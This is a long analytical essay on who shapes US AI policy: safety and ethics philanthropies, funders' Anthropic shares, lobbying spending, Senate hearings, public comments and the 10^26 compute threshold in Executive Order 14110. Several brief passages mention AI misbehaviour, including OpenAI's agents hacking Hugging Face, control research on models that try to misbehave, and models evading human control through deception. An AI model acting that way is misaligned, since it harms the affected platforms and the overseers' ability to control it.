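Researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and corporate power have their own funders. In November 2023 the White House announced that ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, had committed over $200 million to AI in the public interest. The same three belong to Humanity AI, whose pledge averages about $100 million a year. Coefficient expects to commit ten times as much to AI safety in 2026. The gap was far smaller a few years ago, when Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million a year on AI safety.

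Their grantees tend to favour other governance frameworks. MacArthur has supported the AI Now Institute, which Meredith Whittaker co-founded and which campaigns for competition law and limits on data collection. Ford and MacArthur helped launch Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on harms to marginalised communities. Omidyar helped fund the study by Strauss and colleagues that recommended outside access to company data. Here too, selection is a likelier explanation than the foundations dictating these positions, since Gebru was publishing on bias in facial analysis in 2018, before her institute existed.

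The same suspicion therefore applies to both camps, though critics of safety can fairly reply that theirs has much less money.

Safety funders also differ in the policies they favour. Tallinn's stated priorities include certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, which would constrain companies far more than most testing does. He is the strictest of the large safety funders, but his fund is one of the smallest among them. It expects to give about $30 million in 2026, about 3 percent of Coefficient's figure.

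### Who owns Anthropic shares

Several of these donors have also invested in the AI industry. When Anthropic announced its $124 million funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic, also took part. Four of the six funders in the table above are linked to that round, though taking part in it doesn't show how many shares each investor still owns.

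Fortune reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna said that the move would return any gains to philanthropy and remove the appearance of a conflict of interest. The transfer stops the couple from profiting personally, but it also ties the charity's future budget to Anthropic's share price.

Bass (2026), a commentator on X, says the stake is now worth over $7.7 billion and makes up most of Good Ventures Foundation's portfolio. The latest filing on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page can't confirm his figure because it covers 2024, before the transfer, when the foundation had total assets of $7.94 billion. But the figure is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and, according to Fortune (2026), at $965 billion by June 2026. A $500 million stake that grew at the same rate would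 be worth about $7.8 billion, or somewhat less after the company issued new shares. If the foundation's other assets kept their 2024 value, Anthropic would make up about half of the total.

Moskovitz seems uneasy despite his gains from Anthropic's I.P.O. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report from 19 November, the day Anthropic went public. According to the report, he had served as a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board and had repeatedly worried on social media that Anthropic, and AI in general, was advancing too fast for society to control.

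Foundations on the ethics side also own Anthropic shares. Omidyar Network announced that it had bought some and praised the company's "commitment to transparency, accountability, and safety". FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic, and Fortune (2025) reports that FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake for $884 million to repay customers. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that Omidyar's chief executive heard about that sale and immediately called the president of the Ford Foundation, then nearly a dozen other foundation heads. Ford later committed its own money.

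Omidyar holds shares in Anthropic, yet Strauss and colleagues, whom it helped fund, criticised Anthropic and four other developers for neglecting harms from products in use. This is rough evidence that a foundation's Anthropic shares don't determine what its grantees say. The size of the stake presumably matters, though, and Omidyar's is unlikely to be anywhere near half of its assets.

Much more Anthropic money may be coming. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, though the pledges are not legally binding. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* used an estimate that each owned about 1.8 percent of the company, which made the pledges worth $37.8 billion at the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. At a valuation of $965 billion, the same shares would make the pledges worth about $97 billion. In October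 the company promised another 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026).

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He based this on an estimate that the listings would create $370 billion in charitable assets, and assumed that donors would spend a tenth of it each year. The figure covers all causes, and the share that would go to AI safety is unknown. Berger also rejected the idea that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation". Still, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reasonably calls independent scrutiny of frontier AI a "derivative of frontier AI valuations", since many of the companies'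 watchdogs would have to lay people off if the companies' shares collapsed.

### The case against METR and Tarbell

AI safety funding became the subject of a political dispute in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned on 8 September with a warning about AI that spread widely online, and a backlash against safety organisations followed within days. Bass called for a congressional investigation into what he called the "Anthropic Network". Crozier (2026) made a related charge in the *Washington Examiner* article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

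Bass writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside evaluators to assess the risks of the company's models and suggests METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI. But METR's funders depend on Anthropic shares, Bass argues, so METR can't risk hurting the company. Bass adds that the same funders pay for groups such as the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose fellows write alarming articles, and that the alarm creates demand for the rules METR would help to run.

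The organisations' funding and their rules, as Transformer described the rules in March 2026, support parts of this and undermine others.

| Organisation | Some known funding | Rule on money from AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | About $17 million through the Audacious Project, a donor group at TED (2024) | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
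| Tarbell | Coefficient is the main funder of its publication Transformer; Longview has also donated | Refuses company donations from frontier developers and, for now, personal donations from their employees |
| Epoch AI | $68 million from Coefficient over three years | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety | $4 million from Open Philanthropy (2023) | No published rule on donations from employees of frontier developers |

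Bass's claim that METR is on Anthropic's "payroll" is wrong on this evidence. His broader point about dependence is stronger, because METR's and Tarbell's rules cover money that comes directly from a developer or its staff, but not money from a foundation whose wealth is largely a developer's shares. Anthropic's updated safety policy, which Holden Karnofsky led, has a similar gap. It recommends independent outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is Daniela Amodei's husband, has noted that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might do the reviewing.

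There are personal ties as well. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, went on to lead safety at the US government's AI testing body. Transformer reports that Christiano's wife is a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. METR has also hired people from Coefficient and Longview.

Redwood Research would have been an easier target for Bass. It studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to misbehave, and Coefficient gave it $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient staff later recommended giving it more than $70 million for the next two years. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help analyse a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face. So a researcher whose salary depends indirectly on Anthropic's share price was examining Anthropic's main competitor. Nothing suggests that Redwood treated OpenAI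 unfairly, but a court would want to know about the connection.

The organisations' conduct since then is more informative than their rules. In October 2026, a month before Anthropic went public, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

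This weakens the claim that METR can't criticise Anthropic but doesn't fully rebut it, because METR did agree with the conclusion that mattered most to investors.

The Center for AI Safety went further on 18 November, the day before the listing, when it published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web (2026) reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. An organisation that feared for its share of Anthropic's wealth would be unlikely to have chosen that day. But Hendrycks has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, so he is not disinterested either.

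No METR report could count against Bass's theory if he answered that alarming statements also suit the network because they feed the "AI Doom Machine." A reassuring report would protect Anthropic's shares, and a damning one would create demand for METR. A testable version of the theory would predict that METR is harder on OpenAI and Google than on Anthropic when the evidence is equally bad. Comparing METR's reports on the three companies could test that prediction.

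In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026), who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, used AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts and examine where the attacks came from. He found that many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry, the White House or political groups that oppose regulation, while others had no known industry ties. He searched for accounts that were promoting the attacks, so his sample doesn't show what share of all sceptics have such ties. An accusation can also be true even if the people spreading it have a financial motive, and Johnston partly concedes this when he writes that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

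### Influence or selection

Selection explains most of this better than influence does. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago, and Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety before Anthropic existed, so the researchers did not learn to fear AI from people with Anthropic shares to protect. In several cases, donors already feared AI when they bought shares in Anthropic, which had promised to be careful.

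But selection at Coefficient's scale gives its staff some of the power that critics call influence. Coefficient Giving writes that when its staff think an organisation should exist and doesn't, they "consider it part of our jobs to help create it". Its largest AI safety grant so far gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation, for alignment research. Everyone Resolution hires may already believe in the work, but without that grant far fewer people would be doing it, and perhaps more would be doing something else.

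The groups left out suggest how this could affect policy. PauseAI US campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, and its director, Holly Elmore, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer expects PauseAI and MIRI to receive little of the coming Anthropic money, and groups that run evaluations or write practical governance proposals to do well. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so the prediction is mild evidence that Coefficient's grantees can criticise it.

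A refusal alone doesn't prove Elmore right. Coefficient turns down many proposals, including ones it considers good, and its staff may think that protest doesn't work. Whatever the motive, an official in Washington can get advice on testing AI models from several well-staffed organisations, but has fewer places to ask how a pause might work.

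## US hearings, lobbying and public comments on AI

Research on AI can change a law only if officials hear about it. In the United States, experts and companies reach officials by testifying at hearings, lobbying in private and sending written comments when an agency asks for them.

### The Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings

Between May 2023 and September 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on how to regulate AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the 15 hours of testimony and concluded that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry. Her own list of 21 witnesses is more mixed. Eight then worked for technology companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Including everyone she labels as partly or formerly in the industry raises the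 number to 13, but some of them, such as William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, had become critics of the industry. Elsewhere she gives the industry share as ten of sixteen. Three witnesses spoke for publishers and broadcasters, and none for a trade union or a civil rights group.

Leach found that industry witnesses and senators told the same three stories about AI. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman hoped future systems would help cure cancer but admitted that current ones could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, included curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. The second story was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said the genie was "already out of the bottle". The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies build AI with American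 values and that strict regulation belongs to other countries.

These stories gave senators reasons to dismiss some governance frameworks without discussing their merits. Blumenthal said he didn't expect a pause in AI development, because the industry was in a gold rush. Four months earlier, two of that day's witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking for a pause. Rijul Gupta, whose company detects deepfakes, warned senators against China's state-driven rules and called the European approach rights-driven and the American one market-driven. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

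Leach argues that senators took up stories that companies supplied, but the order of her examples only partly supports this. Altman mentioned cancer before Blumenthal. But Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that the genie was out of the bottle, and Dally didn't testify until the third. Senator Chris Coons also worried about Chinese AI at the first hearing, while Gupta spoke at the fifth. The senators may have heard these ideas from companies in private or believed them for years. Leach's study can't settle which, because she set out to find industry-friendly ideas and did not count how often each group of witnesses expressed them.

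She also thinks that talk of future benefits pushed aside present harms, such as automated scams against older people. But the subcommittee did address some present harms, devoting two of its six hearings to journalism and election deepfakes.

### Altman's licensing proposal

At the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away from a developer that broke its safety standards. He also asked for independent audits, and said new laws shouldn't hold back smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale.

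Some critics thought this looked like the kind of capture Stigler described, a barrier against newcomers. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of such accusations when they come from companies that stand to gain, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as an example. Altman's exception for small companies also weakens the charge, though a successful start-up would eventually have needed a licence too.

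Microsoft also supported licensing, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published an outline for a law with a licensing regime under an independent body. The proposal never became federal law. By May 2025 Altman had become less supportive of requiring official permission, and he told Senator Ted Cruz that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous" for American AI. In September 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a different bill that would have required developers to put advanced models through a government testing programme before release.

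OpenAI was famous in 2023 but had little lobbying experience. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had hardly spent time in Washington a few years earlier. Opponents of regulation were better organised. IBM argued against regulating the technology itself at the same hearing where Altman proposed doing so, and Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues add that companies which favour regulation in public are often much less keen in private. An executive who expects Congress to do nothing risks little by asking for a strict law.

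Licensing could just as well have failed for practical reasons. A licensing agency needs staff, a budget and a definition of dangerous capability, and Congress had none of these ready in 2023. Either way, the support of two leading companies and a subcommittee chair was not enough to get licensing adopted.

### What companies spend on lobbying

Companies dominate lobbying on AI. The consumer group Public Citizen found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose 120 percent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that six companies employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

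Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the role of money in politics, collected the six companies' federal lobbying figures for the second quarter of 2026:

| Company | Spending, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links that quarter's rise in spending to bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of stricter rules.

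These totals overstate spending on AI policy because the largest companies also lobby on matters such as digital taxes, trade and privacy, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The companies also don't all want the same laws. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's priorities in the second quarter included export controls and AI safety standards. Export controls limit where Nvidia can sell its chips, so the two companies probably spend some of their lobbying money on opposite sides of the same issue.

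The six companies together spent just under $19 million in the quarter. Coefficient Giving committed more than 18 times as much in August 2026 alone. Most of the safety philanthropies' grants pay for research and new organisations, so their larger spending does not bring proportionally more influence. A lobbyist can ask a senator's staff to change a particular clause the week before a vote, which an alignment laboratory is not set up to do.

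### What people in policy say about company influence

Spending records don't show what happens in lobbying meetings, so Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, researchers, think tank employees and others who follow AI policy. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13 and academic capture in 10. Nine interviewees mentioned companies' control over information, such as OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about earlier models.

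The interviewees described several ways that companies set the agenda. Companies tell lawmakers that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China, an observation that independently supports Leach's account of AI nationalism. They hold workshops for policymakers on which risks matter. They publish their own safety policies, which can become the starting point for a law, and they steer discussions towards technical details that they know better than anyone else. An AI ethics researcher said that the attention given to text and image generators lets military and police uses go unnoticed.

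Staff also move between government and companies. One interviewee recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Companies also help pay for technical experts in congressional offices, and one interviewee thought these experts make the most extreme regulation less likely. Philanthropies have similar access through the AI safety field's policy fellowships.

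The figure of 15 out of 17 measures agreement among the interviewees, not how much influence companies have. Wei and colleagues chose the interviewees partly by convenience, approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, and had put agenda-setting on the list themselves. They did the study at the think tank RAND, with money from its donors, and looked only at corporate influence. One interview was with grantmakers at a technology foundation, who were interviewed as experts on influence even though their own grants might be a source of it.

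Most interviewees worried about weak rules but did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Only three discussed using regulation to hold back competitors, and two of those doubted that it applied. One said that developers had not yet turned their models into successful businesses, which is no longer true. The other said that barriers to entry made no difference when a single training run cost a billion dollars.

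### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in news reports from the US, Britain and the EU. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from bribery to "hyping technologies", and found 249 instances in 100 articles. Many involved companies shaping public debate or getting around existing laws. The most common justification, which appeared in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

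The results depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from their own collection of articles about capture, and the other 75 came from a search for Reuters stories around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. Much lobbying happens in private, so the Reuters figure doesn't mean that it is rare. The search also picked out headlines containing "antitrust" or the names of large companies, which may help explain why possible lawbreaking came up so often.

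Two members of the team read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had no mechanism in common. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any mechanism they couldn't agree on, but another team could easily have reached a different total.

Birhane and colleagues also define capture mechanisms much more broadly than Wei and colleagues define capture, counting a company's exaggeration of what its product can do even if no official changes a rule. They say that they do not measure the extent of capture, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. They recommend more support for civil society groups and independent audits, and their laboratory's funders include the MacArthur Foundation and a branch of the Omidyar Group. They too have an interest in the outcome, though this doesn't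 make them wrong. Their list is a useful guide to what to look for, but the number 249 is weak evidence of how common capture is.

### Who gives evidence to federal agencies

Public comments leave a better record than private meetings. Before a US agency issues a new rule, it generally has to publish a draft and consider the comments it receives. Agencies also ask for comments on broader questions. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments from 40 federal consultations (dockets) about AI. They left out comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and used language models to help find and classify the sources each comment cited.

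Tran and colleagues found little evidence for some scholars' fear that companies overwhelm agencies with technical material that nobody else can match. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited more laws and government documents than individual businesses did, so companies may leave the legal arguments to them.

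Like businesses, other kinds of organisation promoted their own work. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work. About 5 percent of the commenters (38) made 55 percent of the self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" who broaden the choices open to officials. The evidence for this is thin, since a comment that cites many sources may cite only those that agree with its author. The businesses' evidence may also be stronger than it looks, because they mostly cited websites, which can contain serious technical reports. The categories also don't account for funding. Think tanks funded by Coefficient Giving, Ford and Meta could all count as civil society, and a university comment could rely on company-funded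 research.

Still, the difference in citations is large, and it fits with what is known about lobbying. Businesses seem to cite less evidence but have more access to officials. A company whose lobbyist can meet an official has little need to cite evidence in a public comment, while a university researcher may have no other way to reach officials. Companies can also use meetings to share information about their unreleased models that nobody can cite. A think tank executive told Wei and colleagues that influence may matter most before officials write a draft, which is also before the public can comment on it.

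Some evidence of this early access comes from the states. *Regulating AI* (2026), which looks at committees that advised state governments, reports that 19 of the 35 outsiders who informed one committee came from industry. To test the explanation properly, a researcher would need to compare a company's private requests with its public comment and check which of the two the final text followed.

### Whether officials use what they receive

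Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the comments changed any rules, because many of the 40 consultations have not led to regulation. Research on other subjects is mixed. Studies by Susan Webb Yackee and others, which Tran and colleagues summarise, found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, perhaps to protect the rule in court, so a mention in an official document is poor evidence of influence.

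*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) covers one AI consultation each in Australia (510 submissions), the United States (326) and Colombia (73). The Colombian government took comments for about a week and published its final plan six days later, leaving the draft's structure and content largely unchanged. The US agency asked about AI models with publicly downloadable weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Individuals sent 74 percent of the comments and companies 9 percent. In its report, the agency acknowledged that it had consulted the public but didn't show what difference the comments had made.

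Only Australia explained how it used the submissions. Its government set up a temporary expert group after people asked for specialist oversight, and its response addressed suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurers' association and an anonymous member of the public. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, and a government that doesn't explain its decision may still have listened. The US agency decided against restricting open models for the time being. Many anonymous commenters had argued for open models, but so had Meta, which publishes such models, so the decision doesn't show whose comments influenced it. A US government research programme partly funded the study, but Aaronson and Moreno still criticised a US agency.

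*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains how it took into account more than 60 responses to a published draft. Universities, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of the responses. Such a record makes it much easier to see which arguments changed the text, though it doesn't cover conversations before the draft.

Politics can also matter more than the comments. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) studied the responses when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in 2025. They found in *The People Have Spoken* that businesses broadly wanted light regulation but disagreed on much else, while civil society groups stressed risk and accountability. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the comments with the finished plan and found that in places the plan went further than commenters had suggested. For example, it promised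 to speed up permits for data centres partly by cutting environmental rules. Companies may have asked for this privately, but the administration already wanted deregulation and didn't need their research to persuade it.

Officials also choose whose research to read. A study of US policy documents on many subjects, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that congressional committees and think tanks on opposite political sides relied on largely different research. Only 5 percent of the papers they cited were cited by both sides. If the same is true of AI policy, a funder can gain an audience by supporting researchers whom the party in power already wants to hear, but may lose that audience at the next election.

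## The 2023 US executive order and compute thresholds

Critics who say that philanthropists steer AI policy often cite Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Its Section 4 required companies to notify the federal government if they were training, or planning to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests had found. The think tank RAND, which received $16 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped the White House with the order's text.

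### RAND, Horizon and the White House

RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, already had a long connection with Open Philanthropy. He was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny then held senior posts in the Biden White House until June 2022 and hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy.

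After Matheny moved to RAND, Open Philanthropy began giving RAND money to spend at his discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023, which he put into a policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order. The April gift could have paid for work on the order, but the October one probably came too late.

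That December, Politico reported that a senior RAND information scientist and several colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. Senator Ted Cruz repeated this in a hostile letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). RAND's spokesperson acknowledged the work but described it as initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND has said that Matheny himself had no role in writing the order.

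Cruz adds in his letter that the order contains all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing, so if RAND was already working with the White House by then, his testimony may have reflected the draft rather than inspired it. Cruz also wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, since most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. His claim about personal ties is better supported. In September 2023, Matheny was one of five members of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, a company the order would regulate.

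The other organisation in the dispute is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose first funder was Open Philanthropy. Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year posts. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, they have gone to places including Senate offices, congressional committees, the Department of Defense, RAND and the Brookings Institution. Fortune (2023), summarising an earlier Politico investigation, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington.

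Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called such placements a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that its programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Even if this is true, the fellows may still be disproportionately people who already worry about advanced AI, because such people are more likely to apply. But fellows in Senate offices would have had little say over an executive order, which the White House writes.

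Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Georgetown continued to pay his salary and the federal government reimbursed it, so Open Philanthropy wasn't paying for his government work. By contrast, *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, indirectly paid the salary of an official who became chief of staff at the White House science office. Because several donors were close to the same White House, it is hard to isolate the effect of any one donor.

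### How to calculate training compute

The usual estimate of the number of calculations in a training run is 6 times the number of parameters in the model (the internal values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. The 6 is the sum of about two calculations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

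Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists the same figure. It is 63 percent of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about 6 percent of the order's threshold of 10²⁶. Meta would have needed about 24 trillion training tokens to cross the EU's threshold with a model of this size, and about 240 trillion to cross the order's. The training compute for OpenAI's GPT-4, estimated at 2.2 × 10²⁵, is more than twice the EU's threshold but less than a quarter of the order's.

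A regulator can also estimate training compute from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, about 10,000 chips would take a year to perform 10²⁶ operations. They estimate the cost at around $70 million, based on what they call an optimistic rental price for newer chips. As of July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above the order's general threshold.

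### Where 10²⁶ came from

The 10²⁶ figure appeared in a research paper more than three months before the order. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable models and considered licensing them. To spare small companies and academics, they suggested exempting any model trained with fewer than "(say) 1E26 FLOP" (10²⁶ operations). They estimated that training at this scale would cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone.

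Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed a position at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab, and a ninth had worked on it as a contractor for OpenAI. Four were at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Open Philanthropy has funded. The authors thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, and Holden Karnofsky. Companies and philanthropy were both involved in the paper, so it would be odd to credit its influence to only one of them.

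The order's drafters had probably read the paper or worked with people who had. Both texts cover models that help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control "through means of deception" and obfuscation. This overlap in wording is better evidence than the grants that research reached policy. Although Cruz described Section 4 as a plan to control speech, the order's definition of a dangerous model left out persuasive disinformation, the danger on the paper's list most closely related to speech.

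Officials also changed how the 10²⁶ threshold was used. In the paper, developers below it could relax, while the order required developers above it to report. The order also left out licensing, which would probably have needed a new act of Congress, and relied instead on the Defense Production Act, an older law that lets the government demand information from industry.

The number then appeared in later legislative proposals. Four senators from both parties proposed a framework with a compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a cost of more than $100 million. The cost figure is close to the one in Anderljung and colleagues' paper.

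| Measure | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | In force |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ and over $100 million | Vetoed |
| US AI Diffusion Framework, on exports (2025) | 10²⁶ | Rescinded in 2025 |
| California and New York frontier AI laws (2025) | 10²⁶ | Adopted |

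Most of the research defending compute thresholds came after the order. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a long study of how governments could use computing power to regulate AI, appeared in February 2024, and Heim and Koessler still called the literature "relatively scarce" several months later. A large body of funded research therefore can't have been what persuaded officials to adopt the idea. It seems more likely that a few people with good access to them suggested a number and nobody had a better one ready.

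### Workers, civil rights and privacy

The reporting rule was a small part of a very long order. Other sections dealt with competition, workers, discrimination, consumer protection, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The order directed the Labor Department to write principles for employers who use AI, called for guidance on discrimination by tenant-screening software, and required officials to review the personal data that agencies buy from brokers.

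These provisions had different advocates. Civil rights groups wanted the White House to put its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into practice, and trade unions wanted protection from job losses and automated surveillance at work. Foundations such as Ford and MacArthur support such advocacy, so donors had an interest in several parts of the order.

The order is therefore a poor example of crowding out, since safety researchers and civil rights advocates both got text into it. But Section 4 imposed a duty directly on private developers, while the sections on workers and discrimination mostly directed agencies to write guidance and reports. Tenant advocates could fairly complain about this difference, although the guidance concerned existing housing law and nothing suggests it would have been stronger without Section 4.

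### Is compute a good measure?

Heim and Koessler, both then at GovAI, think compute is the best first filter available. On average, models trained with more compute make fewer errors and can do more. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute will usually get a weaker model. Since compute is expensive, a high threshold doesn't affect small firms.

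They don't think compute measures danger well. More compute tends to go with fewer errors, fewer errors with more ability, and more ability with more risk, but each of these correlations is imprecise. They would therefore use the threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and use tests of what a model can do to decide which precautions its developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also calls compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" but says it is useful because it is easy to measure.

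The obvious alternative to compute thresholds is to regulate dangerous abilities directly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that there is no standard test for these abilities, that two evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model, and that a developer can train a model to get a particular score. Testing also requires an existing model, so an official who wants a warning before training begins has few options besides compute.

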